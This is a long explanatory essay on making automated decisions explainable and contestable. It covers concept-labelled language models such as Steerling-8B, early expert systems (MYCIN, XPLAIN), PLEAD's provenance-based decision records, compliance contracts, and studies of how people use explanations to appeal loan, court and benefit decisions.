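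This is too strong as a claim about the last step. A concept's contribution is part of the sum that produces the word, so removing it and leaving everything else fixed changes the score by exactly that amount. It is harder to tell whether "career gap" is a good name for whatever contributed the 1.8 points. Madsen and colleagues make the same distinction, calling an explanation causally faithful if it gets the effect right and semantically faithful if the description is right too, which it isn't when there is leakage.

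One of their own experiments shows how easily labels can drift. They trained two small models using correct concept labels in place of the models' own guesses. One model kept receiving the correct labels half the time, while for the other the share fell to zero. An automatic judge rated how well the words each concept promoted matched its name. The first model reached about 3.7 out of 5, and the second stalled near 2.6. Yet both did equally well on the language tests, so no one could have told from ordinary performance figures that one had much worse labels.

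Steerling-8B kept a rating of about 3.8 even after Guide Labs stopped supplying correct labels late in training. However, the overlap between named and unknown concepts nearly doubled when the company trained the model to follow instructions. If an employer switched off a named concept for pregnancy, for example, an unknown concept might still carry some of the same information.

The designers' main reply to such doubts is to intervene and see what happens. They add a concept's pattern to the model's activations while it writes, then check whether the text turns to that concept. An automatic judge scored texts for 72 randomly chosen concepts, from 0 to 2:

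| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the pattern, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the pattern, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 |

The third row is the most informative, because the model had not yet been trained to respond to added patterns. The patterns clearly had an effect, which counts against the idea that the labels have no bearing on what the model writes. But the text got worse, and about a third of the concepts, mostly rare ones, never became active however strong the researchers made the patterns.

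Guide Labs then rewarded the model for activating the added concept and for using words associated with it. The scores improved, but they became weaker evidence about the labels because the model had been trained on a task very similar to the test. A model can learn to write about career gaps when someone adds that concept and still use the concept differently when it screens a candidate.

Removing a concept also had side effects. When the team subtracted the pattern for academic and commercial publishing, words about publishing became less likely, but unrelated words such as "breakpoints" became more likely. They solved this with a rule that lets the subtraction lower a word's score but never raise it. The rule is sensible for controlling what a model writes, but someone contesting a decision needs to know what the model would have answered without the concept, and a rule added afterward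 may give a different answer.

The objection applies less to OpenAI's sparse models, because their training used no labels that a model could learn to imitate. People named the units afterward and tested the names by deleting parts of the network and by predicting the models' mistakes. But Gao and colleagues acknowledge that freezing units at their average values is an imperfect measure of faithfulness, and that full confidence would need stricter tests.

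The bracket experiment suggests a convincing test of Steerling-8B, in which the model's designers would use its concepts to predict a surprising error and then look for that error in ordinary use. For a screening model, they could also compare pairs of applications that differ only in a career gap and check whether the named concept accounts for the whole change in the answer. If part of the change came through unknown concepts or the residual, the label would be incomplete.

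### Large enough for a bank, small for a language model

Barbiero, who gave Guide Labs feedback on its paper, calls Steerling-8B the largest publicly available language model of its kind. Some current models have trillions of weights, more than 100 times as many. The models that outperformed it in Guide Labs' comparison are also small and came out in 2025 or earlier, so Steerling-8B trails the leading models of late 2026 by much more than 10%. Guide Labs believes its scaling results show that a readable model at that level is feasible, but nobody has built one.

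Steerling-8B is about 24 times the size of Nubank's larger network and eight times the size of Revolut's largest, so size alone wouldn't stop a bank from adding a concept layer to its credit-scoring model. The bank would have to create a list of concepts for payment histories and label a great many examples. Any useful signals that had no name would end up among the unknown concepts or in the residual.

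Even then, the bank would learn how much of each refusal it can't explain in named concepts, which an ordinary network doesn't show. If those concepts accounted for 90% of one applicant's score and 30% of another's, the bank could have a loan officer look at the second file before sending the letter.

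## Software that records and explains its own decisions

A loan officer reviewing a refusal needs to know where the debt figure came from, which version of the network scored the application and who set the threshold. The software around the network has to supply this information, because even a perfectly readable network wouldn't contain it. Engineers began building programs that could explain their own advice in the 1970s, long before banks used large networks. Those programs followed rules that people had written and could read, but the rules didn't include the reasons behind them.

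### MYCIN and the missing reasons

MYCIN advised doctors on which bacteria might be causing an infection and which antibiotics to prescribe. It was an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists. Rule 543, for example, applied to patients with bacterial meningitis for whom doctors had only circumstantial evidence. If such a patient was taking steroids, this counted as evidence for E. coli and two other kinds of bacteria.

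Whenever MYCIN asked a question, the doctor could type WHY. Clancey's *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, edited from a 1983 article, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether a patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defenses. The doctor types WHY three times, and MYCIN replies first with a rule about suppressed immunity, then with one about steroids, and finally with rule 543, which connects steroids to the bacteria.

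These answers were faithful because MYCIN took them from the rules it was using. But it could not explain why a rule was right. One rule barred it from prescribing tetracycline to children under eight. The reason is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN contained neither fact, since it could avoid the drug without them. A doctor treating a child who might die without tetracycline would want to know that the rule was meant only to protect the teeth.

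MYCIN also tried its rules in the order people had entered them. If it asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only explanation might be that the alcoholism rule was number 535 and the steroid rule was number 543.

Clancey discovered these gaps when he tried to use the rules to teach medical students. Asking the experts didn't always fill them, because doctors often couldn't explain why the rules they followed were correct, or answered slowly and tentatively. A justification could also be false and still help students remember a rule. For example, students learned that a low glucose level in the fluid around the brain points to a bacterial infection because bacteria eat glucose, an explanation that biological research later discredited.

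### XPLAIN kept the reasoning

At MIT, William Swartout worked on a program that recommended doses of digitalis, a heart drug whose effective dose is close to its poisonous one. The original program explained its decisions by translating its code into English. For a patient with high calcium, it reported that it had set "the factor of reduction due to hypercalcemia to 0.75". This was accurate, but a doctor couldn't learn from it why calcium mattered.

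In the spring of 1979, Swartout had medical students and fellows try the program and ask questions aloud. Some asked how it calculated a figure, and others asked why a recommendation made sense. A translation of the code could answer only the first kind of question. Swartout (1983), in *XPLAIN*, compares such a program to someone who bakes a cake from a recipe without knowing what the baking powder is for. The programmer had known the medical reasons but had not put them in the code, because it worked without them.

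His solution was to have a second program write the digitalis advisor and keep a trace of how it did so. Swartout gave the second program two kinds of knowledge:

- Medical facts, such as that high calcium, low potassium and digitalis each make parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can be fatal.
- Principles of treatment, such as that if a condition makes a drug more dangerous, the advisor should check for that condition and reduce the dose if it is present.

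The program searched the facts for every condition that fitted the principle. It found high calcium and low potassium, and wrote a separate check for each. It stored these steps in a tree, with the general goal of administering digitalis at the top and single operations at the bottom. When a doctor asked why the advisor wanted to know the calcium level, the software looked up the branch that had produced the question. It could answer that high calcium and digitalis have the same dangerous effect, so it would lower the dose if calcium was high.

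This was an early form of the argument that explanations have to be built in. If a program's designers don't record their reasons while designing it, studying the finished code may not recover them. Neches, Swartout and Moore argue in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems* that the same omission makes expert systems hard to maintain.

The argument carries over only partly to neural networks. XPLAIN prompted the developer for any numerical constants it required. It could therefore explain why high calcium called for a lower dose, but presumably not why the dose should fall by a quarter rather than a third. A neural network consists almost entirely of such numbers, and training sets them without following any medical or financial principle that software could store. But people still make many of the choices around a network, such as which data to buy, where to set the threshold and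 when to involve a loan officer, and they can write down their reasons.

A recorded reason can still be a bad one. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) writes that the explanation for a rule helps people understand why someone wrote it, and improve it later, but doesn't prove that the rule is correct. In the 1970s, he and his colleagues had thought of such explanations as objective documentation of why a rule was correct.

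### From a legal duty to a sentence

The British research project PLEAD extended the idea from the program to the whole procedure around it. *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design* (Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues, 2022) describes a method with three phases: requirement analysis, technical design and validation. The researchers tried it on a bank's decision on a credit card application and on the allocation of school places, two examples they developed with a credit reference agency and a local education authority.

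Requirement analysis produces a list of every explanation the software must be able to give. *A Typology of Explanations for Explainability-by-Design* (Tsakalakis, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues, 2024) assigns this work to a "legal engineer", who mediates between the compliance staff and the programmers. For each explanation, the list gives at least the minimum content and a sample text. In the credit card example, one entry comes from data protection law, which requires the bank to tell the applicant that the decision was automated and which main data the decision was based on. The sample text mentions the information in her application and a score from a credit agency.

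Entries can also come from sources other than laws. *Explainability by design* (Moreau and Huynh, 2022) suggests that an organization should be able to answer questions such as how it checked a model before using it, or what someone can do to correct the data.

In the technical design phase, a data engineer turns the list into working software in four steps:

1. The engineer decides what the main application must log about each decision. This log captures the decision's provenance, meaning where everything in it came from and who was responsible.
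2. For each explanation, the engineer writes a query that starts at the decision and follows the links back to the facts the explanation needs.
3. The engineer turns each sample sentence into a template, with gaps for the results of the query.
4. The engineer loads all of this into a separate service, the Explanation Assistant, which receives the logs and produces explanations on request.

PLEAD's provenance records use PROV, a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium. It has three basic categories: entities, such as a credit report or a decision; activities, such as calculating a score; and agents, which can be people, companies or programs. Links connect items in these categories. For example, one link attributes a debt figure to the agency that supplied it, and another connects the figure to the calculation that used it. Anyone can follow these links from the refusal back to the data,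 the model, the threshold rule and the people responsible.

One of the templates produces sentences such as "Your credit score was impacted by your salary and a late payment", with a reference to each record. A setting changes "your" to "the borrower's" for the bank's staff. Huynh and colleagues chose templates over generative AI because a language model can produce false statements, and a legally required explanation must not mislead.

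Swartout warned against prepared text because programmers can change the code and forget to change the words that describe it. PLEAD reduces this danger by filling gaps in its prepared sentences from the log of the actual decision, but the fixed wording can still overstate what the log shows. The query that fills the gaps collects all the credit records from which the decision derives. If the engineer has linked every record that the model receives, the explanation will list a late payment even if the network gave it no weight. The log then shows that the bank used the late payment as an input, but not that the payment affected the score.

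In the last phase, validation, the people responsible for the application check whether the explanations serve their purpose. Huynh and colleagues asked eight people at the credit agency and four on a school admissions team for their opinions, which were overwhelmingly positive. All twelve worked for organizations that would send such explanations, so their approval is weak evidence that a rejected applicant could use one.

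### A record of the loan refusal

The table below shows what a decision record might look like for the woman whose loan application the bank refused. In this example, she applied on 3 September and the bank used the small network with two units, which receives her income and debts but not her late payments. Using the record does not require looking inside the network, so a large network could have the same kind of record. The dates and version numbers are fictional.

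| Item | Entry | Source or responsible party |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 32,000 euros | Payslips from the applicant, 3 September |
| Debts | 9,000 euros | Credit agency, figure dated 12 February |
| Late payments | Two, not sent to the model | Credit agency |
| Model | Version 4.1, with a fingerprint of its weights | Risk department, approved for use until 31 August |
| Estimate | 0.74 | Scoring service, 3 September |
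| Threshold | 0.80 | Credit committee, rule of 1 January |
| Outcome | Refused, because 0.74 is below 0.80 | Lending software |
| Human review | None | None |

The fingerprint is a short code that software calculates from the file of weights. If anyone changes a weight, the code changes, so the bank can later check that it is rerunning the same model.

If the applicant paid off 3,000 euros in April, she can see that the debt figure is older than her payment. A reviewer who has her receipt can correct the figure and run the model again, which gets her the loan. The record also shows which company has to correct its files so that the next lender doesn't receive the same outdated figure.

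The bank also used the wrong model, since its approval for version 4.1 ended three days before she applied. Running her data through the approved version might not change the result, but without these entries nobody would know to check.

The last line would contradict a letter that claimed a loan officer had considered her case. But to show that a review was genuine, a record should include the officer's name, what he could see and what he was allowed to change. Even a log showing that he had the file open for ten minutes doesn't prove that he read it. Figures for many cases are better evidence. If an officer has confirmed all of the last 2,000 refusals, a court may reasonably doubt that he is reviewing them.

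A record can also expose a false reason. In its letter, the bank blamed her late payments, but the record shows they were never entered into the model. If they had been, the record couldn't show whether they affected the decision.

The same limit affects the second applicant, whose estimate falls when his income rises. His record would contain an income of 10,000 euros, debts of 20,000, an approved model and an estimate of 0.22, all correct. The fault is in the weights, and nothing in the record would reveal it. The record would help only someone who already suspected the fault, by identifying which version of the model to test with a higher income.

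Huynh and colleagues say their method doesn't explain the inner workings of a model. They suggest adding the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP to the record. A bank that does this should label the output with the method that produced it, because storing an attribution doesn't make it faithful to the model.

### What the records cost

The records are cheap to store. Even with a copy of the transaction history that a large network takes as input, a record might take up only 10 kilobytes. A bank that scores 100 million customers every day would then need one terabyte of storage a day, whereas saving the activations would require ten petabytes.

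Huynh and colleagues also measured how much work the technical design took:

| | Credit card | School places |
|---|---|---|
| Required explanations | 7 | 4 |
| Sentences | 34 | 12 |
| Working time in person-days | 29.6 | 3.2 |
| Working time per sentence | 6.5 hours | 2 hours |

The credit card example came first, and its figure includes some of the work on the Explanation Assistant. For the school places, the engineers could reuse the finished service, so Huynh and colleagues consider two hours per sentence more typical. Once written, the twelve sentences can serve every family that applies for a school place, so the work doesn't grow with the number of decisions.

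These figures leave out much of what a real bank would pay for. The engineers worked with simulated decisions and didn't connect the service to an existing lending system. Connecting it could easily take longer than writing the templates. The figures also exclude the legal analysis. The three engineers had co-written the paper and knew the method well, though they had no graphical tools, which could have made the work faster. The team estimated the engineers' time from the dates on which they had changed files.

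The engineers had to revise earlier work 13 times, sometimes because an explanation needed information that the application hadn't logged. In a test, they could add the missing field and run the example again, but a bank that discovers the gap during a dispute can add the field only for future customers. This is the best practical argument for building in a record early, and it applies whether or not anyone can interpret the model.

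### When several companies hold the evidence

The bank can complete every line of such a record only if its suppliers cooperate. The suppliers' records also have to cover the model's inputs and the software around it because, as Piernot and Jankov point out, even an unchanged model can behave differently when these change. A test from the spring may therefore not describe what the system does in the autumn.

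Suppose an employer screens job applications with a vendor's software, which sends each application to a language model run by a third company. In June, the vendor adds "prefer continuous employment" to the model's instructions. In July, the employer rejects a candidate with a career gap, and in September she asks why. The employer has her application and the result, "not recommended". The company that runs the model may have deleted the vendor's request. Only the vendor can say which instructions the model was given in July, and the candidate has no contract with the vendor.

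Small gaps in records add up across a long chain of companies. If each of five companies has complete records for 95% of decisions, and the gaps occur independently, only about 77% of decisions (0.95⁵) have complete records across the whole chain.

Provenance records can help because they attribute each item to somebody. One of PLEAD's templates, for example, links each entry in the electoral register to the company that supplied it. But a link to a supplier is only useful if the supplier has kept what the link refers to. The employer therefore needs a contract that requires the vendor to return a version number with every result and to keep the matching instructions for as long as a candidate can complain. It should negotiate these terms before it buys the software. The Houston school district had no such terms with the supplier of its teacher scores.

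### Designing for disputes

An applicant who has a complete record of a decision still needs someone to review it. *Human intervention in automated decision-making* (2019) points out that a right to human intervention can fail if people lack the information they need to use it, or if the human reviewer introduces new biases. The paper proposes "contestability by design", which makes the ability to dispute a decision a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

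Researchers have since proposed many ways to put this into practice. The proposals for the system itself fall into five groups, shown here with examples of what a bank could build.

| Feature | Example for a bank |
|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | A second model scores each application, and staff examine the cases in which the two models disagree |
| Interactive control | A loan officer can correct an entry, add information or override the result |
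| Explanations | The customer learns which data and rules the bank applied, and can try out different figures |
| Requests for human review | The refusal letter contains a link through which she can submit evidence and discuss it with someone who can change the decision |
| Tools for outside scrutiny | Consumer groups and regulators can see documentation and test results for the whole system |

Six more proposals concern how people develop and run the system. Before building it, a bank would assess the possible harm and decide who may contest what. It would let the people affected argue with the developers about which data to use and what the model should predict. It would test the system during development and monitor it after launch, treating successful appeals as a warning that something is wrong. It would also train the staff who work with the system and let outside bodies inspect it.

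Appeals could warn the bank of faults in the model that individual records don't reveal. One customer with an unexpectedly low estimate learns nothing from his own file, but if 50 customers complain that their estimates fell after a pay raise, the bank has reason to look for a fault in the model. Someone has to collect and compare the complaints for this to work, and customers could do so themselves if the bank published anonymous summaries of its appeals.

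Each of these ideas has limits. An appeals process still puts the burden on the person who was refused, and people with little time or confidence may never use it. A company can invite people to take part in the design and then ignore them. Human reviewers can make worse decisions than the software they correct, so a bank would have to measure the accuracy of both. Few researchers have tested these features in working systems, so there is little evidence about which ones lead to more decisions being corrected.

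### Checking a black box against written rules

A person who contests a decision may not care how the software reached it if she can show that the software broke a rule. *Contestable Black Boxes* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou et al., 2020) proposes that each organization write a "compliance contract" that states, in a form that a computer can check, the rules its system must follow. Lawyers and programmers identify the relevant laws and turn them into specific requirements, which the programmers then translate into a formal language. The organization discusses the result with its staff and, ideally, with users and regulators. If someone contests a decision, a separate program checks whether the system followed the rules in that case.

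Their example is the German airline Lufthansa, whose pricing software raised fares by up to 30% after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Lufthansa responded to complaints by saying that the algorithm had acted autonomously. The German competition authority replied that this made no difference, though it eventually cleared the airline. Aler Tubella and colleagues turn the authority's concerns into two rules:

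- The airline must sell all the seats in a cheaper price tier before it offers seats in a more expensive one.
- The price range of a tier must stay within 30% of its average on the same route and day over the previous five years.

If the average was 200 euros, the second rule allows prices from 140 to 260 euros. Checking whether a price follows the rule requires a record of past prices but no knowledge of how the algorithm set them.

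The same approach could catch the fault that affects the second loan applicant. The bank could adopt the rule that a higher income must never lower the estimate if everything else stays the same. The checker would run his application with an income of 10,000 euros and again with 15,000. The estimate would fall from 0.22 to 0.20, which breaks the rule. The applicant wouldn't have to understand the network or even suspect this fault, but somebody would need to think of the rule before he complained.

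Many legal requirements are harder to translate. A rule against unjustified discrimination, for example, depends on what counts as a justification and on facts about the world that the software doesn't have. Aler Tubella and colleagues expect their method to work best where the rules are clear and mostly concern the system's own behavior. They also warn that the detailed records it needs may conflict with privacy, and they hadn't yet tried the method in a real system. Because checking every decision could be slow and expensive, they suggest it may be better to check only those that people contest. That would miss anyone who was wronged but didn't complain.

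Agreeing on the rules in advance also carries a risk. If a regulator has approved the rules, the company can dismiss a complaint about legality by showing that it followed them. A customer then has to argue that the rules themselves are too weak. In the Lufthansa example, the permitted deviation of 30% happens to equal the largest price increase that followed the bankruptcy.

### Explanations that have to be correct

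Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026) set a stricter standard in *In Terms of Explainability*. They call a system self-explainable only if it produces the explanation of its own behaviour. In their example, a smart coffee machine fails to complete a customer's order, and an app on his phone later tells him that the machine was being cleaned. If the app is a separate system, the machine is explainable but not self-explainable. By the same definition, PLEAD's Explanation Assistant makes a bank's lending software explainable but not self-explainable, unless one treats the two programs as a single system.

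Leue and colleagues derive nine requirements for such systems. For example, an explanation's content and presentation must suit its audience, and the system should be able to adjust the explanation's timing. The most demanding requirement is correctness, which means the explanation has to follow from provably correct models of the system and its surroundings. Their definition of an explanation includes this requirement, along with a measurable contribution to someone's understanding.

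An engineer could meet this standard for a coffee machine's cleaning cycle, or for the rule that refuses every application with an estimate below 0.80. Nobody has a provably correct model of a large network that is simple enough to explain a refusal, so the definition, taken literally, would rule out most of what banks now say about why a network weighed the data as it did. Leue and colleagues illustrate their requirements with two invented traffic scenarios, and they haven't shown that a system with a large network could meet those requirements. They also concede that a completely correct model of a system's surroundings is a problem.

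Article 25 of the GDPR requires organizations, taking cost and risk into account, to build safeguards into their systems from the moment they decide how to process personal data. Loredan argues in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that explanations are among these safeguards. Under her model, the organization describes the system in general before any decision, including its data sources, the most influential factors and any thresholds. After a decision, a person who asks receives an account of the factors in their own case, a comparison with a better outcome and the name of someone to contact. The organization would also have to document from the start why it chose a particular explanation method.

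Loredan leaves open what should happen to systems already in use that can't explain individual decisions. In 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission suggested relying on traceability, auditability and transparency in such cases. A decision record provides traceability, and a stored copy of the model lets auditors test it. According to Loredan, no European court or regulator has yet decided whether that would be enough. It would be enough for the applicant with the outdated debt figure, but the man whose raise lowers his estimate would still depend on an auditor thinking to test for that effect.

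## Studies with people who receive, check or assess explanations

An auditor can run a model thousands of times, but a rejected applicant usually has one letter and must decide what to do about it. The bank will reverse a wrong refusal only if she notices the error and appeals, and a reviewer then agrees with her. Leaving aside people who appeal on a hunch,

share of wrong refusals reversed = share that applicants notice × share of those they appeal × share of those that reviewers correct

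If applicants notice 60% of a bank's wrong refusals and appeal half of those, and reviewers correct 70% of the appealed cases, the bank reverses 21% of all its wrong refusals. An explanation could raise one of these shares and lower another. In many experiments, researchers measure none of these shares and instead ask people whether they trust a decision or consider it fair.

### Rating the fairness of a loan refusal

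Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, tested explanations, human oversight and the right to contest in a single online experiment. Each of the 267 participants read about Kim, a fictional customer whose bank had turned down a loan application. The story varied in four ways:

- Participants saw either just the list of facts Kim had supplied, or also the weight of each fact and the changes that would have led to approval.
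- The process was fully automatic, or a bank employee stepped in when the algorithm's confidence was low.
- Kim could not contest the refusal, could object and send more information to the same system, or could ask a different person to decide again.
- The loan was for a house or for a holiday.

This makes 24 versions, and each participant read one. They then rated the fairness of the information Kim received, of the procedure and of the process overall, on a scale from −3 to 3. The team reported effects as partial eta squared:

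ηp² = variation due to the feature / (variation due to the feature + unexplained variation)

Psychologists usually call anything above about 0.14 a large effect.

| Feature | Rating | ηp² |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Fairness of the information | 0.22 |
| Right to contest | Fairness of the procedure | 0.14 |
| Human oversight | Fairness of the procedure | Below 0.01 |

The data were about seven times as likely if human oversight made no difference as if it did, which is evidence against an effect and not just a failure to find one. However, the employee in the story saw only the cases in which the algorithm was unsure, so the experiment didn't test a process in which a person considers every case.

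The fairness of the procedure predicted overall fairness more strongly than the fairness of the information did, with regression coefficients of 0.87 and 0.27. A bank that wants customers to see its process as fair might therefore gain more from offering an appeals process than from improving the letters that explain its decisions.

Participants had a low opinion of the appeals process, though. Their average rating of whether Kim had a voice in the procedure was negative in all three conditions, at −1.84 without a right to contest, −0.81 with a right to object and −0.65 with a new decision-maker. Ratings of Kim's influence over the outcome were also negative, and the right to contest improved them by at most about half a point.

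Yurrita and colleagues found no sign that participants valued the right to contest more when Kim had an explanation. One might expect them to, since the law treats an explanation as making that right usable. Their participants never had to write an appeal, though, and people may not realize they need reasons until they try to argue without them.

Before the main experiment, the team showed 58 people five kinds of explanation for a loan refusal and asked which would give the customer the most useful information for contesting it. Weights combined with counterfactuals received 29% of the choices, weights with a plus or minus sign 21%, and counterfactuals alone 17%. The counterfactuals that the Court of Justice suggested show a customer what to change, but 28 of the 58 participants wanted to dispute which factors the bank used and how much each counted.

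These are only preferences, and people can prefer an explanation that doesn't help them. The team hadn't planted an error in Kim's file, so they couldn't test whether one explanation made errors easier to find. They used a fictional customer because people tend to call a process fair when it gives them what they want. This reduces that bias, but a participant who spends eight minutes on Kim's problem has less reason to look for a mistake than someone who has just lost a house.

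In a separate study, Yurrita and co-authors interviewed 21 people who had rented out their homes. When they imagined contesting a decision themselves, they wanted someone to help them make sense of it, support while they contested it and clarity about who was responsible. Software can provide some of that, but much of it is work for a caseworker or an adviser.

### Why fewer people might appeal

Explanations can also make people less willing to appeal. Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI, according to ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a press release of 10 November 2026. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third got no explanation.

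On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one, and emotional trust rose from 2.72 to 3.60. The intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 in the group that learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 in the group that learned how it had reached its recommendation. The press release doesn't give how much the answers varied, so these differences can't be converted into the measure that Yurrita and colleagues used.

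The researchers present this as good news for the legitimacy of courts. It may be, since someone who understands why she lost can avoid spending time and money on a hopeless appeal. In *A cold, technical decision-maker* (2020), a study based on workshops in four countries, one American participant said that "you need the explanation to make the appeal", while another pointed out that an explanation might show there was no reason to appeal. Both can be true, depending on whether the decision was right.

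Suppose a court makes 100 rulings against people, 20 of them wrong. The fictional numbers below show two ways explanations could reduce appeals from 70 to 50.

| | Appeals against the 20 wrong rulings | Appeals against the 80 correct rulings | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| Explanations that inform | 18 | 32 | 50 |
| Explanations that only reassure | 10 | 40 | 50 |

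Four more victims of a wrong ruling appeal when they receive informative explanations, and four fewer appeal when the explanations are reassuring. Researchers can't distinguish between these effects if they record only the total number of people who intend to appeal.

The Dublin results suggest that the explanations lowered participants' intention to appeal at least partly by reassuring them. An explanation of how the AI worked gave participants little information about whether it had got their own case right, but it reduced their intention to appeal by 0.80 points, almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself (0.93 points). If a system really is reliable, a person has some reason to expect her appeal to fail, but she would need to know its error rate to judge whether it is reliable.

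Respect was the strongest link between explanations and trust, accounting for 61% to 72% of the relationship. Marius Claudy, one of the researchers, says that explanations signal that the court respects people's need to understand. But a polite, plausible and false letter could send the same signal. The bank's letter about late payments, which had nothing to do with the refusal, might have stopped the loan applicant from appealing.

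Explanations can also encourage people to object. Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, cite an experiment in which counterfactuals revealed inconsistencies in a system and led participants to challenge the whole system. This fits the example of the borrower who would have got a loan by asking for slightly more. An explanation that exposes an absurd rule gives people more to object to than a smooth description of the procedure does.

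Evidence from real cases would help to settle the matter, but the Nuffield Foundation's review *AI and justice* (July 2026) found no study of how individuals were affected when an AI-assisted process sorted, advised on or decided their cases in a UK justice setting. Evaluators had mostly measured efficiency and how well the tools performed their tasks.

### Checking a model's predictions

A loan officer or a judge who checks a model's output has a different task from the person who receives it. Rudin expects a readable model to help these reviewers, because they can see which facts it leaves out. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested that idea in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), using four experiments with 3,800 participants in total.

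In one study, participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of Manhattan with the help of a model. The model was a weighted sum of either two facts (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the prediction. The researchers compared the groups on apartments for which all of them received the same prediction, so any difference in behavior came from how the model was presented.

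In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated apartment prices, about a fifth of them without a model. Those with a model first guessed what it would predict, then saw its prediction, and finally gave their own estimate. The last apartment was chosen so that the model's prediction would be far too high. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for every bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms.

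People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. The effect size, calculated from the published test results, is about 0.13 on the scale used for the loan experiment. The short, readable model improved comprehension, but it didn't make people follow its predictions more closely on ordinary apartments, even though it was more accurate than they were.

On the trap apartment, people who could see the weights corrected the model less than people who couldn't. The effect was small, about 0.01, but rose to about 0.03 when the team repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices typical of the whole country. All the groups that had a model gave higher estimates for this apartment than the group without one, probably because seeing the model's figure raised their estimates.

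This result is a problem for Rudin's argument. Participants with the readable two-fact model could see that it ignored the number of bedrooms and that the apartment had only one bedroom. They could have noticed the omission, but on average, seeing the model's weights still made people worse at correcting the prediction.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights were distracting people from the apartment itself. Two further experiments support this. In one, about 1,000 participants estimated all the prices before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than their counterparts in the earlier experiments. In the other, the gap between participants who saw the weights and those who did not essentially disappeared among those shown a note that an apartment had an unusual layout.

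Both remedies also work with a model that people can't interpret. A bank can ask a loan officer to form a view of the file before seeing the network's estimate, and it can flag an applicant whose data are unusual without interpreting the network's activations. These changes to the review procedure may do more for error detection than replacing the network, at least where the problem is an unusual case that a person would recognize if they looked.

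The length of a readable model also matters. People who saw all eight weights were the worst at guessing the model's predictions and the least accurate at estimating prices, though the team hadn't set out to test this and noticed it only afterwards. Many credit models use far more than eight facts, so a reviewer might do better with the few lines of the model that contributed most to one customer's result, with the full model available on request.

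The house-price experiments are a weak test because the participants were online workers on a flat fee with no training in valuing property, and the main evidence on mistakes comes from one invented apartment. A loan officer who uses the same scorecard for years would know where it goes wrong. Despite these results, readable models could still help people find faults before a model is used. An engineer with time to study the weights could see that a third bathroom adds 350,000 dollars to the predicted price of a one-bedroom apartment, and could fix it.

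After-the-fact explanations can have a similar drawback. They may make little difference when an output is accurate, but keep people's judgments closer to it when it is wrong. Someone who is given a reason for a number has to reject both to disagree.

### Asking the experts

Lawyers and regulators ask whether a person could use an explanation to exercise her rights. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, showed legal experts several explanations of a bank's automated credit decision, including SHAP values and descriptions of similar customers who got a different result. They collected nine questionnaires and interviewed six legal professionals.

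The experts found the explanations hard to understand and uninformative. They didn't agree that any one method complied with the GDPR, and they judged a method largely by whether it would let a customer use her rights. They also raised the problem that the bank and the customer want different things from an explanation. The bank usually chooses the method, so it can choose one that satisfies the rules but reveals little.

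The study had too few participants to measure how common these objections are, but it does identify objections to investigate. State and colleagues left out systems designed to be transparent from the start, but they argue that their conclusions apply to those systems too, since even a model that specialists call interpretable can be too complicated for a customer.

Schmude and colleagues interviewed 14 experts on AI regulation about a case that supports this. France's family benefits agency, CAF, uses a model to predict which of 13 million households may have been overpaid, and investigates about 100,000 of them a year. The model is a logistic regression, which specialists can read. In October 2024, civil society organizations nevertheless alleged that the system discriminated against marginalized groups.

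The experts sorted 40 cards describing ways to explain or contest a decision, then advised both a fictional beneficiary accused of fraud and the agency itself. They distinguished explanations that describe how a system works from those that justify it. For example, the beneficiary might learn from a description that a change in her income raised her score, but she would need a justification to learn why such a change is a good reason to investigate someone. MYCIN's users had the same problem when the program could display a rule but not the reasons for it.

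In their position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, Kolarova and Schmude (2025) argue that people need both kinds, and that justifications influence whether people accept or contest a decision. They report no experiment. If they are right, justifications carry the same risk as the court explanations in the Dublin study, because a persuasive reason for a policy doesn't show that the agency applied it correctly to a particular household.

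The experts also distinguished courts from other channels, such as complaints to the agency, and individual challenges from collective ones. A beneficiary may be able to correct her own income figure alone, but she can hardly prove discrimination without other people's results. They warned that neither explanations nor appeals achieve much if the policy behind the system is flawed. For example, explaining a fraud score does not address a beneficiary's objection to being scored at all.

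A third kind of expert assessment rates the explanation methods. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* scores ten widely used methods from 1 to 5 on several properties. ChatGPT drafted the scores from the researchers' guidelines, and the researchers then revised every score against the literature. Three of the ten methods are especially relevant to a loan refusal, including DiCE, a program that searches for counterfactuals.

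| Method | Names only factors that mattered | Misses no factor that mattered | Gives similar people similar explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 |

DiCE's lowest mark means that two nearly identical applicants could receive different advice. This matters more to an applicant who wants to compare her treatment with her neighbor's than to one who only needs to know one way that would actually get her a loan.

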